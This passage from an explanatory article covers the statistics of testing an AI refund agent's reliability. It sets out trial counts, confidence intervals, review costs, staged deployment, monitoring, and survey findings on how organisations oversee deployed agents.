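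The 95% describes the test rather than the agent, and means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more will pass at most one time in 20. This holds only if the shop fixes the number of trials beforehand and accepts the first result. An agent with a 1% failure rate that took 14 such tests would have a 51% chance of passing at least one.

The shop can also decide in advance to allow a failure, but it then needs a longer test. With one failure allowed, the condition becomes

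$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}\le 0.05$$

and the number of trials for a 1% claim rises from 299 to 473. The longer test is fairer to good agents, as the last two columns show.

| Failures allowed | Trials for a claim of "below 1%" | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
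| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |

An agent that fails half as often as the shop allows would still fail the shortest test, which has 299 trials, more than three times out of four. A shop that can run only that many trials should expect to reject some agents that are good enough.

### Why repeated runs count for less

These numbers assume that every trial is a different request, picked at random. Running 60 requests five times each also gives 300 results, but they contain less information, because if a request is too hard for the agent, all five runs are likely to fail.

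The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike the runs of one task are. With $N$ tasks, $m$ runs of each, and a variance of $\sigma^2$ for a single run, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Without the correlation, the variance would be $\sigma^2/Nm$, so dividing the number of runs by the bracket gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, the shop's 300 runs are equivalent to 300/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 100, independent trials. With a correlation of two thirds, about the level in several of the coding and science results described earlier, they are equivalent to 82.

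More repetition hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.5, 60 requests can never be worth more than 120 independent trials, however often the agent repeats them. The shop should spend its money on new requests instead. For an error-free result, the formula is only a rough guide, since nobody can estimate a correlation from runs that all passed. The cautious choice is to count each of the 60 requests once, which supports a claim that the error rate is below about 5%, not 1%.

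The simplest way to avoid counting repeats as new evidence is to average the runs of each task and calculate the interval from those averages. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends this because pooled runs are not independent. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents that analyse biological data, uses this method with three runs per task, so an agent that passes two runs of a task contributes a single value of two thirds.

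Requests written from one template, or sent by one customer, may also succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recalculated the standard errors for two popular benchmarks whose questions come in groups, and found that the corrected figure could be over three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Because a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, a threefold difference means that the questions gave only as much information as a ninth as many independent ones.

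A single correlation can mislead when the work has degrees of quality. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates whether a run clears a basic hurdle from how well it scores afterwards, by calculating one correlation from the scores of all runs and another from only those that clear the hurdle. For a refund agent, the second correlation could show whether its replies are equally clear each time it pays the right amount.

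Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks, because task difficulty then affects both versions. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. They assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For the agent whose scores varied least in their data, eight runs would be enough to detect a one-point improvement. A ten-point improvement might be detectable in a single run.

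### Error bars for small tests

The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors each way, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue for using other methods when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

In a simulation of 80,000 small tests with known success rates, the usual "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time when tests had 100 questions. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results many times, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

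Two other methods did well. One is the Wilson interval, where $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $z$ is 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The other is a Bayesian interval, calculated by first assuming that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely and then updating on the results. The shop's 50 high-value refunds show how much the choice of method can matter.

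| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.0% |
| 2 failures in 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 1.2% to 13.5% |

In the first row, the usual method implies that an agent with 50 correct answers is certain never to fail. In the second, its range includes a negative failure rate and leaves out rates of 10% to 13% that the data don't rule out. The other two methods give an upper limit of about 7% in the first row, slightly more than the 6% from the $3/n$ shortcut, because they allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range instead of 5% at the upper end alone.

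For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected standard errors were too small in short tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage. The comparison somewhat favours that model because the simulated data followed the same assumptions, but when the researchers changed those assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works with thousands of questions, but give no exact number at which it becomes safe.

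### Working out the required failure rate from costs

The number of trials needed depends on the failure rate the shop wants to rule out, which it can calculate from its costs. Suppose the shop is considering letting the agent settle refunds above $200, which staff now handle. These refunds average $600, and the shop recovers a third of the money it pays out wrongly, so a failure costs $400 on average.

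Let $f$ be the agent's failure rate, $L$ the loss from a failure, $s$ the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and $c$ the cost of a review. Without review, each request costs $fL$ in expected losses. With review, it costs $c+(1-s)fL$. Review therefore pays when

$$s\,f\,L>c$$

If a review costs $2, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $400, review saves money only when the agent's failure rate is above 2/(0.8 × 400), or 0.625%.

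The full comparison includes staff doing the job themselves. Suppose each request costs $4 in staff time and staff get 1% of requests wrong, while the agent costs 50 cents per request to run.

| Agent's failure rate | Agent alone | Agent with review | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $1.70 | $2.74 | $8.00 |
| 0.625% | $3.00 | $3.00 | $8.00 |
| 2% | $8.50 | $4.10 | $8.00 |
| 8% | $32.50 | $8.90 | $8.00 |

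With review, the agent is worth using up to a failure rate of about 6.9%, eleven times the highest rate acceptable when it works alone, so it can be useful long before it is reliable enough to leave unattended.

Showing that the error rate is below 0.625% takes 478 error-free trials. The shop gets ten high-value requests a month, so it would need about four years of records to reach 478. It should keep the reviewer for these refunds, however well the agent has done so far.

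A failure on a plain return costs only $40, so review saves money only if the agent's failure rate is above 6.25%. The agent failed 4 of 100 plain returns in the weighted test, but the Wilson interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so the test can't settle whether review is worthwhile. If the rate stayed at 4%, about 500 trials would bring the upper end below 6.25%. The shop receives that many plain returns in three weeks.

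The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the loss. A refund to a stranger may also reveal a customer's address, and the customer bears part of that harm. A company may also have to pay for its agent's false statements, as Air Canada did in 2024 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger. If the loss is hard to estimate, the shop can work backwards from its decision, since choosing not to review assumes that $L$ is less than $c/(sf)$.

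### Sending doubtful cases to staff

Reviewing every request is expensive, so the shop might review only those on which the agent reports low confidence. Whether this works depends on discrimination, the chance that the agent reported higher confidence on a success than on a failure.

Suppose the agent fails 100 of 1,000 requests and staff have time to review the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. The table assumes that confidence scores for successes and failures follow separate bell curves with the same spread.

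| Discrimination | Failures among the 200 reviewed | Failure rate among the 800 not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than chance) | 20 | 10.0% |
| 0.57 | 27 | 9.1% |
| 0.7 | 42 | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 76 | 3.0% |
| 1.0 (perfect) | 100 | 0% |

The most accurate agent on GAIA had a discrimination score of 0.57, and at that level, reviewing a fifth of the work hardly improves the rest. Most agents did even worse on τ-bench, whose tasks are closer to refunds. A shop should measure discrimination on its own requests before relying on this method.

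Good calibration isn't enough to identify which refunds need review. At the costs above, a high-value refund needs review whenever its chance of failure exceeds 0.625%, or the agent's confidence is below 99.4%. If the agent reports confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, its scores are too coarse to separate refunds just above that threshold from those just below it. The shop can choose cases more dependably by refund size and payment method, because it can read both from the order.

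Some organisations get the confidence score from a separate LLM judge. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. Every team that used an LLM judge also had experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, a team can't tell how many errors the judge marks as high-confidence. If experts find no errors in a random sample of 300 high-confidence cases, the $3/n$ shortcut gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate among all such cases.

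### From the test to live work

Passing the test justifies a cautious start. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) advises organisations to set thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety that an agent must meet before it leaves the test environment. The thresholds should depend on the work and be higher for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant.

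The shop can first run the agent alongside its staff without letting it act. The agent receives each live request and records what it would do, while staff settle the request as usual. This adds evidence on new requests that earlier tests couldn't have included, and on the shop's real systems at busy times. At 1,000 requests a month, 299 trials take nine days. But customers are answering staff, so the shop can't see how they would respond to the agent's questions. Someone also has to decide who was right whenever the agent and the staff disagree.

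Next, the agent can prepare refunds that staff approve with a click. Customers now deal with the agent, and the share of its proposals that staff change gives a running estimate of its failure rate. That estimate is too low if staff approve by habit, which the shop can check by planting errors. If staff catch 40 of 50, they catch 80%, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. The shop can also use this measured share as $s$ in the cost calculation instead of guessing.

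Limited permissions reduce the loss from each failure. Teams in the study by Pan and colleagues used several kinds:

- One agent that investigates software incidents can read the systems and write a report, but only engineers can change anything.
- Some agents that can make changes do so in an isolated copy first, where fixed rules check the result.
- Another agent has the same access rights as the employee using it.

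For refunds, the payment system could reject any request from the agent above $50 and hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. Princeton University considers being able to undo an action especially important where nobody reviews the agent's work beforehand. Such restrictions make a higher failure rate tolerable, but they aren't evidence of how often the agent fails.

The shop can then let the agent settle a small share of requests alone and increase the share in steps. It should choose the requests at random within each type, because an agent that starts with the easy ones will look better than it is. Real consequences, such as complaints and disputed payments, first appear at this stage. They arrive late, so each step has to last longer than customers usually take to complain. In one case from Pan and colleagues, an insurance AI agent's mistakes were discovered only through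 financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

A result from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, suggests how large the steps should be. Suppose a system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and nobody had any grounds beforehand for expecting a high or low failure rate. The chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

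$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 300 refunds without a failure, the chance that the next 100 all succeed is 75%. The chance falls to 50% for the next 300 and 23% for the next 1,000. A shop that moved straight from 300 refunds to a full month's work should expect at least one failure and have a plan for handling it.

Monitoring continues after the last step, because customers and systems change. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (NIST, 2026) describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real settings as well as evaluate them beforehand. The size of the monthly sample determines what monitoring can detect. Suppose staff recheck 100 random requests a month, expect a failure rate of 1%, and investigate if they find four or more failures. The chance of a false alarm is about 2% each month. But if the failure rate tripled to 3%, they would investigate in only 35% of months,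 so the shop would take about three months on average to notice. If they checked 300 requests a month and investigated at eight or more failures, they would have about a two-thirds chance of detecting the change in the first month.

Princeton University also recommends reporting and classifying each incident, for instance as a failure of consistency or predictability. A count of failures shows that something has changed, and the classification helps engineers find out what.

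### When the count starts again

Suppose the agent makes its first mistake on request 250 and an engineer rewrites its instructions to prevent it. The 249 successes before it came from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage from a bad repair has no upper limit. They see no way to gain high confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

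This applies even more to an agent, because a new sentence in its instructions can affect every request, not just the kind it was meant for. Any change to the model, scaffold, tools or instructions should therefore restart the count. The earlier successes can still be used as evidence, but with less weight, like results from another company. Expanding the agent's permissions doesn't change the evidence on tasks it already did, but the new actions need their own trials.

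Providers update their models often, so Princeton University recommends repeating the evaluation regularly. Pan and colleagues report that instructions, scaffolds and tests become fitted to one model's behaviour, so a newer model can break a working process. For this reason, one team had to keep old models running alongside the new ones.

At 1,000 requests a month, it takes three months of live work to support a claim of a 0.1% failure rate. If the provider replaces the model every two months, the shop will never finish testing any one version. It can instead run old requests in copies of its systems, which might take a night, provided it has nearly 3,000 requests that nobody has used to improve the agent.

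The count of trials also has to start again when an agent moves to another organisation. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is. Demand profiles are an attempt to measure this for AI models, though so far mostly for questions and coding tasks.

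### Failures too rare to test for

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the reliability the shop wants to prove. The last column below assumes that the trials come from the shop's own 1,000 requests a month.

| Success rate to prove | Error-free trials | Time to collect the requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 9 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3 months |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 2.5 years |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 25 years |

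The last three rows cover the range that Rabanser and colleagues suggest for high-stakes unattended work. A busy shop can run enough trials to test the lowest of the three, but not the highest.

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish reliability at this level.

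Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around the limit. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

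Evidence from other sources is of limited help. Suppose a developer has used the same method for ten agents and all ten met their targets. If we assume no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next agent will miss its target. Adding a second agent to check the first may also help little, because both may fail on the same requests. If each fails on 1% of requests, both will fail on only one in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But in experiments, separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, and two agents built on similar models may well do the same.

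Butler and Finelli found one exception. Testing becomes feasible if a system handles few cases and engineers can test each one quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could show that it meets the flight computer's standard. Refund requests take longer to test, but an agent can work through thousands in parallel, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

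The quality of the test limits what the trials can prove. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and observed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt had moved to whether the simulation and the scoring were correct. To prove 99.999% reliability, the shop would need about 300,000 realistic, different requests and a scoring rule that almost never passes a bad refund. If the rule missed one failure in five, an agent with a failure rate 25% above the claimed limit would be as likely to pass as the shop had intended for an agent exactly at the limit. If the rule missed every failure of one kind, no number of trials would reveal them.

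They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper. Other writers had taken it to set a fixed limit on how much reliability anyone could prove, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that it changes with technology.

The practical solution is to arrange the work so that it doesn't depend on extreme reliability. Under British guidance from 1993, engineers at nuclear plants were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and they were to add separate protection. The shop can do the same with a few lines of code in the payment system that block a second refund for the same item. Such a simple rule is much easier to check completely than an agent, and it works even if the agent fails in a way nobody has seen before.

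### What organisations do in practice

The study by Pan and colleagues, presented at ICML in 2026, is the most detailed account of agents in production. Besides the interviews, it includes a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Reliability was their main difficulty. In the survey, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, while 17% chose compliance.

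Few of the interviewed teams do anything like the calculations above. Fifteen of the 20 had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons between versions in live use. The other five built their own tests, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people doing the work.

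People check the output instead. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% an LLM judge and 42% fixed rules (they could choose more than one). In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance, as in an insurance process that always checks coverage, then medical need, then risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with automatic checks.

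Teams often start with their own employees, who can spot mistakes and suffer less from them than customers would. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%.

These figures come from April to November 2025, before the current models, and from people the researchers could reach through events and professional networks. Many percentages rest on 30 to 70 answers. Pan and colleagues also interviewed teams whose agents had reached at least a pilot, so the study can't show whether failed projects had used the same precautions. It also doesn't compare failure rates between teams that test formally and teams that don't. It does show that many organisations already use agents without proving a low failure rate, and that they limit what the agents can do and have people check the results.
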